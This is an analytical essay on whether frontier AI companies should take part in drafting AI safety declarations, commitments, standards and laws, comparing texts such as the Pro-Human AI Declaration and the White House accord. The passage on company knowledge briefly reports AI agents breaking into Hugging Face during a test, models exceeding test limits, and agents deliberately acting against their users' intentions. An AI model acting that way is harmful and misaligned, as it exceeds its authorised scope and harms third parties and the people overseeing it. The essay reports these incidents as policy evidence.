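# Whether AI companies should take part in drafting safety declarations and standards

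## The dispute and the kinds of document involved

Since about 2017, governments, technology companies and campaign groups have published many texts on how to develop artificial intelligence (AI) safely. Some are lists of principles, some are promises, and a few are law. People often disagree about who should write them, and especially about whether the companies that build AI systems should help. The dispute is sharpest over frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. These companies know the most about the models and have the most to lose from strict rules.

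Two texts from 2026 show the extremes of company involvement in drafting. In March a coalition published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which it had drafted without any AI company. One of its principles is that AI companies "must not be allowed undue influence over rules that govern them". On 29 September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page about their own safety duties. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had drafted it. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports by Semafor and Politico that Zuckerberg circulated the draft and that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and administration officials helped to shape it.

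The two texts are hard to compare directly because they serve different purposes. The coalition made demands of other people, while the six companies made promises about their own conduct, which nobody else could have made for them. It therefore helps to sort the documents by kind before comparing who wrote them.

### Five kinds of document

They run here from the least legal force to the most.

A declaration is a public statement of principles or demands that is not binding by itself. The Bletchley Declaration came out of the first AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom hosted in November 2023. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), 28 governments and the European Union signed it, agreeing to identify shared risks, build common scientific evidence about them and develop corresponding policies. A signatory that did none of this would face embarrassment at most.

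A voluntary commitment is a promise by a company about its own conduct, with no legal penalty for breaking it. In July 2023 the Biden White House announced such commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised, among other things, to test their systems for dangerous biological, cyber and self-replication abilities and to share what they learned about risks. The commitments covered only future models more powerful than any then available, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced that eight more companies had joined that September. In May 2024, around the AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several continents promised to publish outlines of how they would measure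 the risks of their frontier models, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*.

Some texts combine declaration and commitment. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which governments and companies signed together in November, sets out general principles and includes a promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models.

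A standard is a document specific enough that someone can check whether a product or organisation meets it. "Carry out a risk assessment at planned intervals and keep the records" comes much closer to this than "manage AI risks responsibly", which is too vague to be a standard because two honest inspectors could disagree about whether a firm had done so. ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023, sets similarly specific requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and an outside certifier can audit against them. It is voluntary unless a customer, a regulator or a law requires it.

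A code of practice sets out in detail one accepted way to meet a legal duty. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 does this for the duties that the EU AI Act places on developers of general-purpose models. A developer may decline to sign, but it must then show the regulator that it meets those duties in some other way.

A statute, such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), is law. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties from those that do not. Drafting continues after a statute passes, and companies can try to influence the choices California makes while implementing SB 53. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that these choices will affect AI governance across the United States and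 abroad. There is no federal equivalent yet, but Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious federal proposals as of 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

Wording can also move from a weaker kind of document to a stronger one. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the signatories of the September accord agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards, and the text leaves open the possibility that its measures will later enter law or regulation. The accord had no timeline, but by early December, Hashim and colleagues report, the White House's new "SI Force" had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A company that helps draft a text without legal force may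 therefore be drafting part of a later rule, and anyone judging its role has to guess whether the wording will become binding.

### What taking part can mean

A company can take part in the making of any of these documents in five ways. From least to most control over the result, they are:

1. Supplying facts, such as test results, incident records or an explanation of how a model works. The drafters decide what to do with them.
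2. Commenting on drafts. The drafters read the comments and may ignore them.
3. Writing text, as Zuckerberg did for the September accord.
4. Voting on the text or holding a veto over it. With a veto, one company can stop a clause that everybody else wants.
5. Paying for the work. A sponsor can influence who does the drafting and can end it by withdrawing the money.

This order is rough, since a company that pays a levy fixed by law may have less influence over a text than a company with one vote in ten. Industry funding is still under discussion, however. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a body to test the most powerful models before release. He wrote that its funding would "likely mostly come from industry" because it would need first-rate technical staff and a great deal of computing power. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards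 body* includes the passage.

A company has some power in even a minor role if it can refuse to take part. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation quoted by Computer Weekly, complained in 2024 that the UK's AI Safety Institute could get access to models only if the companies agreed. Companies can also have a veto in practice without any rule that grants one. Zuckerberg described the September text as "an accord that the whole industry could come to", and a drafter with that aim has a strong reason to drop any clause that a large company refuses. It is hard to say how strong that reason is, since the accord went ahead without Microsoft and Amazon. Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were both at the White House lunch where the other executives agreed to it.

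Signing a finished text is separate from all five. Mustafa Suleyman, an AI executive at Microsoft, signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, although no company helped draft it. His name is on the list of people, which is separate from the list of organisations, and his signature does not commit Microsoft to anything. A company that drafts one text also may not sign the next. Meta's chief executive drafted the White House accord, but six weeks later Meta did not sign the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that Google did not sign either, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among the ten companies that did.

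Whether companies should take part therefore depends on the document and on the company's role in drafting it. A voluntary commitment requires companies to take part, because it is a promise they make. A company should not hold a veto over a statute, because the legislature would then have given its job away. Harder cases include whether company engineers should write the technical clauses of a standard, and whether a company that comments on a code of practice should see its critics' comments. Someone can consistently say yes to one and no to another. Much of the public argument goes astray because one side is thinking about companies voting on a document and the other about companies supplying facts for it.

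AI companies also disagree among themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. CNA quotes him as saying that the dispute is about who writes the rules, who is let in and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but fears that three or four larger rivals will write them.

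### Three drafting arrangements

The combinations of roles that occur in practice fall into three broad arrangements.

Drafting is independent when no company that the text binds or targets writes it, votes on it or pays for it. Companies may still supply facts and send comments. The coalition behind the March declaration excluded them more strictly than this. The EU code is a milder case, in which independent experts wrote the text and consulted the companies. A declaration that governments negotiate among themselves also counts as independent, provided that no company wrote the text, which is not always easy for outsiders to establish.

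In company-led drafting, the companies write the text and decide when it is done, sometimes with officials taking part. The September accord is one example. Another is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in 2023 to formulate best practices, among other tasks, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan a larger project, a Standards Authority for Frontier AI modelled on FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, which means that its industry funds it and it writes and applies rules for its members. FINRA answers to a government agency, but the three AI companies are going ahead without government oversight, according to The Information's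 *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and would leave each firm responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

In a multi-stakeholder body, companies and civil society draft or decide together, often with governments. Civil society here means organisations that are neither government nor business, such as unions, churches, consumer groups and campaign groups. A well-known example is the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded in 2016 and many non-profit groups have since joined. A body can be called multi-stakeholder but be company-led in practice, for instance if unions may speak but only companies may vote. Civil society groups have also complained of being excluded. More than 100 unions and other organisations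 signed an open letter calling the Bletchley summit "a missed opportunity" because it had left out workers and others whom AI affects directly. At Seoul six months later, according to Computer Weekly, the governments affirmed the importance of "active multi-stakeholder collaboration".

### The main texts from 2017 to December 2026

"None" in the last column means that no court or regulator can penalise a signatory merely for ignoring the text.

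| Text | Who drafted it | Who signed or adopted it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles, January 2017 | Participants in a Future of Life Institute conference, company researchers among them | Several thousand individuals | None |
| White House commitments, July and September 2023 | The Biden White House, in talks with the companies | Seven companies, then eight more | None |
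| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Governments | 28 governments and the EU | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001, December 2023 | Experts from national standards bodies, company employees among them | Nobody signs; organisations can seek certification | None by itself; a contract or law can require it |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Governments | Ten governments and the EU | None |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | The British and South Korean governments, with the companies | 16 companies at launch | None |
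| EU AI Act, 2024 | European Commission, Parliament and Council | European Parliament and Council | Binding, with fines |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, July 2025 | Independent experts, after consulting companies and others | Most large developers, though not Meta | Voluntary; one accepted way to meet duties under the AI Act |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | California legislators | Legislature and governor | Binding, with civil penalties |
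| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | A coalition, without AI companies | 908 people and 313 organisations | None |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Zuckerberg, with help from Huang and officials | Six companies | None |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026 | The French presidency hosted the talks and published the text | Six governments and ten companies | None |

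The documents that company executives drafted have no legal force. This is partly true by definition, since only a legislature can pass a statute. Companies may still have influenced the statutes through lobbying, which a column headed "who drafted it" would not show.

### The two cases

The case for excluding AI companies starts from their interests. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that this could look like "moat digging". The strongest version of the argument has five premises.

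- E1: A company gains from rules that are weak, vague or harder on its rivals than on itself.
- E2: A company that writes, votes on or pays for a text can bend it towards that interest, often in ways that outsiders cannot see.
- E3: Drafters can get the technical knowledge they need without giving companies any of those three roles.
- E4: The public and legislators have better reason to trust a text whose authors do not profit from it.
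- E5: A voluntary text that companies helped to write weakens support for binding law, because legislators can say that the problem is in hand.
- Conclusion: Companies should at most supply facts and comments, and for some texts not even that.

The case for including AI companies starts from what only they can contribute. When the first White House commitments appeared, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, welcomed them in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* and hoped they would lead to something binding. The strongest version of the case for inclusion again has five premises.

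- I1: Frontier companies know things about their models, tests and incidents that outsiders do not, and drafters without this knowledge write duties that miss the real hazards or that nobody can carry out.
- I2: Much of this knowledge comes out only when company staff work on the wording itself, and written comments are a poor substitute.
- I3: Companies are likelier to sign, and to keep, rules that they helped to write.
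- I4: Where no binding law exists, the companies' own promises are the quickest restraint to be had, and they prepare the ground for law by showing what is feasible.
- I5: Balanced votes, published drafts and outside checks can keep the companies' influence within bounds.
- Conclusion: Companies should help to write the texts that govern them, under safeguards.

The cases for and against company participation contradict each other on two questions of fact: whether drafters can get the companies' knowledge without letting them write the text, and whether voluntary texts delay or hasten binding law. Their other claims are compatible. The company that knows most about a model can also have the strongest motive to bias the rules in its own favor, and proposals for a limited role, in which companies inform the drafters but neither write nor vote, assume that both are true.

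## Declarations written without companies

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* was drafted without AI companies, as the case for exclusion recommends. A declaration is the easiest kind of document to write without them because it needs nobody's consent. The coalition's text is public and easy to compare with earlier ones, but it is harder to tell how much the companies' absence shaped it, because the organisers also chose who took part.

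### How the coalition wrote it

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has worked on extreme risks from new technology since 2014, brought the coalition together. Hardin (2026), in the institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, writes that participants drafted the text at several in-person workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify it. Nguyen (2026), who spoke to some of the participants for *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that about 90 people came to New Orleans, among them church leaders, trade unionists, conservative academics and progressive organisers. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the institute, had invited them, and they did not know who else was coming until they arrived. Nguyen places the meeting in early January, but the institute's copy of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* gives the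 dates as 26–28 January, which is probably right because the institute ran the event.

The meeting took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, could not get to New Orleans but helped write the text.

The result was 33 principles under five headings. According to Nguyen, at least 94% of the 90 people attending approved each principle, so none had more than about five dissenters. The institute wrote the preamble itself, and signatories say only that they agree with "the spirit" of the principles. One signatory, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the largest American union federation, published a supplement with eight demands of its own, the first for stronger labour rights and more collective bargaining. The principles do not mention collective bargaining,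 and a coalition that included conservative groups might not have agreed on it. Another signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, noted that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work before they could become policy.

The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, told Nguyen that this was "a very deliberate design choice". At other events on AI and society, she had seen corporate interests dominate "just by nature of their size and weight and funding capabilities". A large company can send more people and prepare them better, so its concerns may fill the agenda even if each employee is sincere. Javorsky was describing an informal version of capture, in which rules gradually come to favour the industry they regulate. Her evidence is her own experience of such events. She also said that the New Orleans group reached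 agreement unusually fast without the companies, but the choice of guests could explain that just as well.

### The same convenor with companies in the room

In 2017 the institute had run a similar exercise with companies present, a conference at Asilomar in California that produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. Nguyen writes that the event drew over 100 leading figures in technology. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis signed or endorsed the principles, as did representatives of Google, Intel and Apple.

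The two texts have more in common than their reputations suggest. Both sets of drafters wrote that humans should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI systems, and that the prosperity AI creates should be shared broadly. Where the texts differ, the later one is usually harder on companies.

| Subject | Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | Pro-Human AI Declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for harm | Designers and builders have a moral stake in how people use their systems | Developers and deployers bear legal liability for defects, misrepresentation and inadequate safety controls |
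| Company executives | Nothing | Criminal penalties for banned systems aimed at children and for catastrophic harm |
| After a failure | It should be possible to find out why | It should be possible to find out why and who is responsible |
| Self-improving or self-replicating systems | Strict safety and control measures | Developers must not build them |
| Superintelligence | Only in the service of widely shared ideals and for all humanity | No development without broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in |
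| Who makes the rules | Healthy exchange between researchers and policymakers | Independent safety standards, and no undue company influence |
| Cooperation between developers | Teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety | Nothing |
| Research on safe and beneficial use | Investors in AI should fund it | Nothing |
| Autonomous weapons | Avoid an arms race in lethal ones | Nothing specific, but no AI system may control weapons of mass destruction |

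The 2026 declaration's clause on failures keeps the Asilomar sentence almost word for word and adds "as well as who is responsible". The declaration also calls for exposing companies to lawsuits and executives to prison, which nothing in the Asilomar text would have done. Its clause against undue influence is also new, as are its demands for drug-style safety testing of chatbots and a ban on government bailouts for AI companies.

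The later text also lost some valuable content. It has no clause on funding safety research or on safety cooperation between rival developers. Joe Allen, a guest who used to report for Steve Bannon's *War Room*, told Nguyen that people in New Orleans quickly agreed that AI alone should not run lethal autonomous weapons, yet the principles cover only weapons of mass destruction. They also do not mention human extinction, while the Asilomar text named existential risks. These gaps may simply reflect a change of audience. The Asilomar participants wrote largely for researchers, who can act on a clause about research culture, while the 2026 coalition wanted to persuade legislators and voters.

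In 2017, company researchers at Asilomar let through at least one impractical demand of the kind that supporters of company participation might expect them to keep out. The clause requires that it be possible to ascertain why a system caused harm. This is very hard to meet in full, because engineers often cannot explain why a large neural network produced a particular output. The clause got through again in 2026, without company researchers present. It does little damage in a declaration, because nobody has to comply with it, but it would matter a great deal in a standard, where an inspector would have to decide whether a company had met the requirement.

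The companies' presence could plausibly have softened the earlier text. In 2017 the institute kept a principle only if at least 90% of the attendees supported it. Under that rule, company staff could have blocked a demand for their own legal liability by voting together if they made up more than a tenth of the attendees, though this doesn't show that anyone proposed such a clause. The near-unanimity in 2026 can't be credited to excluding companies, because the institute had reached nearly the same level of agreement with them in the room.

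Comparing two texts written nine years apart cannot show that excluding companies caused the difference between them. In 2017 OpenAI was a small non-profit, Anthropic and xAI did not exist, and hardly anyone worried about children forming attachments to chatbots. The institute's aims had also changed. According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, the institute published an open letter in 2023 that called for a pause of at least six months in training the most advanced systems and drew more than 30,000 signatures. In October 2025 it issued a statement on superintelligence. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* lists the statement's two conditions for allowing its development: wide agreement among scientists that the work would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The declaration's superintelligence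 clause has the same two conditions in nearly the same words, so the institute had settled on the substance of that clause three months before the New Orleans meeting.

Anthony Aguirre, another co-founder, told Nguyen that the declaration was not an attempt to redo Asilomar. He described former colleagues who now ran major corporations and were racing to build artificial general intelligence before their rivals. If his account is right, the same events led the institute both to stop inviting companies and to want tougher rules, so it might well have published much the same demands even if a few company researchers had attended. A clearer test of companies' influence would put the same question to two similar groups in the same month, one with company staff and one without.

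### A comparison of 112 documents

The nearest substitute is *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein, Biddle and colleagues, 2021), a study of 112 documents from 25 countries that public bodies, companies and non-governmental organisations published between 2016 and mid-2019. The researchers drew up a list of 25 ethical topics and coded how many each document covered and how deeply. They also assessed how far each document engaged with law and regulation and how participatory its drafting had been.

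Documents from NGOs and public bodies covered more topics than documents from companies, engaged more with law and regulation, and came from more participatory processes. This fits the contrast between Asilomar and New Orleans. The documents were written over too short a period for nine years of technical change to explain the differences between them.

The study compares texts by companies with texts by others, so it still doesn't show what happens when companies join another group's drafting process, which is mostly what the dispute over participation is about. A company that publishes AI principles is usually making promises about its own products, so it has less reason than a ministry to discuss regulation. A document can also cover many topics without being strict about any of them. Sorting documents by the sector that issued them also hides mixed authorship. For example, the Asilomar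 Principles came from a non-profit, but company researchers helped to write them.

### Independent of whom?

The declaration appears to meet the basic test of independent drafting, which is that the targeted companies took no part. But people usually take "independent" to mean that nobody with a stake in the outcome could decide the wording. Drafters who are independent of the companies can still depend on another interest, so it helps to ask who paid, who chose the drafters, who could watch them and what else the convenor was trying to achieve.

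The money seems to have come from outside the AI industry. The institute, which hosted the New Orleans meeting, is rich for a campaign group. Its largest known gift, in 2021, came from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Musk gave it $10 million for research grants in 2015, eight years before he founded xAI. The declaration would restrict xAI as much as anyone, so any influence his gift bought did not last.

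The choice of guests is a more serious problem. The meeting page of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* lists about 100 people, a dozen of whom worked for the institute. Some of those listed may not have come, but if all the staff attended and voted, they cast roughly one vote in eight. The page also lists the heads of two small AI firms, neither a frontier developer, so the claim that nobody from the industry was there may need a small qualification.

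The list is politically broad, with think tanks of the left and the right, but the groups' views on AI vary much less. Many guests came from organisations that already campaigned for tighter control of the technology, and Nguyen describes the invited groups as fed up with large technology companies brushing off their concerns. Because the organisers chose who voted, it is unsurprising that the guests approved a ban on superintelligence by 94% or more, and we learn little from the vote.

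Secrecy let progressives and allies of Donald Trump look for common ground without their own supporters watching, and some might not have come otherwise. But it makes this problem worse, because outsiders cannot find out who proposed a clause, who objected to it or what the group rejected. Critics of company drafting complain about the same kind of hidden influence. They would have to accept that the complaint applies here too, or argue that hidden influence matters less when nobody stands to make money from it.

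That argument has some force. The institute doesn't profit from strict rules the way a developer profits from weak ones, but it does have a campaign to win. Hardin reports that it launched an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human, with a budget of up to $8 million, in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Weingarten saw the declaration as a mission statement for a coalition that could make lawmakers nervous. The campaign group Ekō later opened a public sign-up page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, where it names Musk and Altman as billionaires racing to conquer AI. According to Dawn, critics in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse the institute of doom-mongering that would slow innovation and let China gain ground.

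The declaration is independent of the AI companies but relies heavily on its convenor. Legislators can reasonably treat it as the position of a broad group of critics. It is not really presented as a neutral finding about what AI rules should contain, and legislators would be wrong to treat it as one.

### Signatures from inside the companies

The declaration's website now displays Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft as one of four headline signatories. The institute did not name him among its leading endorsers in March, so he probably signed some time after the launch, when the wording was already settled. His signature is therefore weak evidence that a company helped draft the declaration.

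It is unclear what Suleyman meant by signing. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes the company as working towards superintelligence that serves people, yet he signed a text that would prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. He may expect those conditions to be met before his company develops it, or he may think that agreeing with "the spirit" of 33 principles leaves him free to depart from any one of them. Either way, his signature is weak evidence against the idea that company leaders sign only what they helped to write, because they can easily sign a text that commits them to nothing specific.

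On 28 July 2026 a much larger group of people at AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked Washington to back international work on technical and political tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, as quoted in The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. The list of signatories that GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied that day in *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The list included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. By the next day the count had reached 1,224 and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

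This statement completely fails the test of independent drafting, yet its signatories asked for the means to slow down their own work. That casts some doubt on the premise that companies always want weak rules. But employees also have interests and consciences separate from their company's, and a quarter of the signatories chose to stay anonymous, perhaps because they expected trouble at work.

A sceptic can answer that the request suited the companies. A firm that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and Fortune (2026) notes the long-held belief that an American pause would give China an advantage. An international effort would remove both worries. Fortune also reports that the Trump administration had been restricting the release of advanced models that summer under few clear rules. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of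 another. Executives in that position might prefer almost any predictable system. Almost half the signatures came from a single company, so the list is poor evidence about the industry as a whole.

The request was for tools that somebody might later use to set a limit. An earlier statement also set no limit itself. In September 2025 more than 200 people, including senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called for international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* points out that the text did not specify the red lines and that the chief executives of the three companies did not sign. Company employees evidently will sign public calls for restraint, but in these two cases the request named no limit that their employers could already be breaking. The New Orleans coalition, with nobody from those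 companies present, demanded criminal penalties for executives. The contrast is the same as with Asilomar, but these texts were written within a year of each other. The groups again had different aims, so the contrast remains only suggestive.

The two camps also overlap. The Standard reports that the non-profit Encode AI supported the employees' statement, and Encode also signed the declaration. A campaign group can exclude companies from drafting one text and still work with their staff on another.

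### The institute's poll

The institute also tried to show that the public agreed with the principles. On 19 and 20 February 2026, after the New Orleans meeting and before the launch, it and the firm Tavern Research surveyed 1,004 likely American voters online. Javorsky told Nguyen that civil society groups gathered in a room might think they were representative and had to check their views with "real people".

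Most of the headline results come from pairs of opposing statements. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) summarises the main pair. In Statement A, AI serves people and does not replace them, humans stay in charge, society prevents concentrations of power, children and relationships are protected, privacy rights are strong and companies answer for harm. In Statement B, AI moves fast without heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works. Respondents preferred Statement A by 80% to 10%, including 89% of Kamala Harris voters and 73% of Trump voters.

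Respondents also rated individual principles, and 69% agreed with banning superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe, while 9% disagreed. A larger share, 72%, agreed that AI companies must not have undue influence over the rules that govern them.

The wording explains part of these margins. Statement A combines half a dozen attractive things and mentions no drawbacks, such as slower medical research or more expensive services. Someone who cares only about children's safety, or only about privacy, has to choose it. There was no middle option, such as moderate rules with company advice. People in surveys also tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable, especially when they aren't shown the opposite view, which helps explain the agreement with the single principles. The institute wrote the principles, published the poll and was spending money to promote the same ideas,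 so it had good reason to prefer favourable wording.

The institute's margin of error, 4.7 percentage points, is also wider than the margin of about 3.1 points for a simple random sample of 1,004 people. The difference presumably comes from weighting, in which pollsters count some answers more than others to make the sample match the electorate. A simple random sample of about 435 people would have the same 4.7-point margin. The wider margin hardly matters here because the two main statements are 70 points apart. The direction of the result is probably sound, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

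The poll also allows a rough comparison of the guests' views with the public's. At least 94% of the people in New Orleans backed the superintelligence clause, compared with 69% of voters. Most of the remaining voters were undecided, and about 88% of those who took a side agreed with the clause. The guests were much surer than the public, but their views on this principle were close to those of voters who had an opinion.

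The poll is nearly useless for finding out who the public thinks should write the rules. "Undue" influence means influence that a company should not have, so a person who wants company engineers to draft technical standards can agree with the principle as readily as a person who wants to keep them out. In another item, 77% favoured independent oversight of highly autonomous systems with real authority, "not just industry self-regulation". People who agree on who should supervise companies can still disagree about who should write the text that the supervisors apply. To find out whether the public trusts a text more when companies had no part in it, pollsters would have to show the same text to two groups and tell only one that companies had helped to write it.

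### The scientists' letter on containment

A more technical text followed on 13 October 2026, when about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter on AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, they proposed an international body to set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a registry of serious security incidents, which should eventually become public. They wanted developers to keep frontier models "air-gapped" (disconnected from outside networks) at first, and under independent oversight. Six companies had by then signed the White House accord, but the scientists argued that voluntary commitments were not enough.

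Their demand is much closer to a standard than anything in the declaration, since an inspector can check whether a computer is connected to the internet. If the scientists wrote the letter without help from the companies it targets, it shows that outsiders with the expertise can write a fairly precise rule. They also made distinctions that weakened their own case. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes their view that some recent break-ins by AI models reflected "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", which ordinary precautions could have prevented.

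Not everyone agreed that a new body was necessary. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had told Reuters a few days earlier that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures, an explanation that partly overlaps with the one in the letter.

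The scientists left the details of the containment standards to the proposed body, which would have to decide how a developer can properly test a cyber-capable model while it is cut off from the networks it might attack. The registry has a similar gap, because it would be only as complete as the reports companies sent to it. When a model breaks out of a test environment, the developer is often the first to know and may be the only one with the logs.

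## Do drafters need the companies' knowledge?

The gaps in the scientists' October letter, over how to test an isolated model and how to get complete incident reports, are the best reason for bringing companies into the drafting. The argument from knowledge goes as follows:

1. Good rules depend on facts about AI models, such as what they can do, how they fail and which precautions work.
2. Companies hold these facts and outsiders do not.
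3. Companies share the facts fully only if they take part in the drafting.
4. So companies should take part in the drafting.

Here, taking part has to mean writing or voting, because most critics of the companies would already agree to let them send in facts and comments.

### Who holds the facts

Drafters don't need the companies' knowledge to write a statement of values. How a model works internally doesn't settle whether executives should face prison for catastrophic harm, and an engineer's view on that counts for no more than a teacher's. Some clauses in declarations rest on technical facts, such as the Asilomar clause on explaining failures, but a declaration can still be useful if one of its clauses is impractical.

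To write a standard such as "test every model for hacking ability before release", drafters have to know which tests exist, what they cost and what a good result means. Nobody, including the companies, knows all of this, so the companies' participation won't fill every gap. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively.

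Companies have practical experience with safety procedures. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that research on AI risk could take decades to mature, and that companies should meanwhile release rough safety commitments, notice what goes wrong and revise them. If he is right, much of the useful knowledge is practical and goes out of date quickly, so drafters need to hear from people who have recently run the procedures. Drafters can get some of this knowledge without giving companies a vote. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI published lessons on designing outside tests in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*.

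The claim that companies hold the facts is about half true, as the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 illustrates. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Only OpenAI had the records of what its agents did and how they reasoned. But The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI did not realise its models were responsible until at least a week after they began to misbehave, and that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then. In August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified further incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a test. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, concedes that developers may lack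 data or expertise in highly specialised or classified areas.

The third premise, that companies share their knowledge fully only if they help with drafting, is the weakest. In May 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, published a risk report covering several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information, The Decoder reports, and METR documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. None of the companies got a drafting role in return. This was not full sharing, because the companies chose what to hand over, but they could also choose what to disclose if they sat on a drafting committee.

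### What an interested adviser will reveal

The standard economic model of this problem comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). It describes an expert who knows something that a decision-maker doesn't and who wants a somewhat different decision. The expert can send any message without penalty, and nobody can check it. Crawford and Sobel proved that, in equilibrium, the expert never reports the exact truth, only a range that contains it.

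Suppose the right strictness for a rule is s, which is equally likely to be any value on a scale from 0 to 1. The company knows s and the drafters don't. The drafters want the rule to be at s, while the company wants it at s − b, where b is how much laxer the company wants the rule to be. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual rule and the one that side wants. Without advice, the drafters do best to pick 0.5, and their average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

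When b = 0.1, the conflict is mild. If the drafters believed any number the company gave them, it would always report 0.1 too low. They would learn to add 0.1, the company would go lower still, and exact numbers would soon carry no information. A less precise message can still be credible. If the company says only whether s is below or above 0.7, the drafters respond with the middle of that range, 0.35 or 0.85. When s is exactly 0.7, the company wants 0.6, which is halfway between those two rules, so it is indifferent between them. For any lower s it prefers 0.35, and for any higher s it prefers 0.85, so it has no reason to lie. The drafters' average loss falls to 0.031. No set of three or more messages is credible at this level of conflict.

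If the drafters instead let the company write the rule, the company always picks s − 0.1, and the drafters' loss is only 0.1², or 0.01. The rule is a little too lax, but it reflects everything the company knows.

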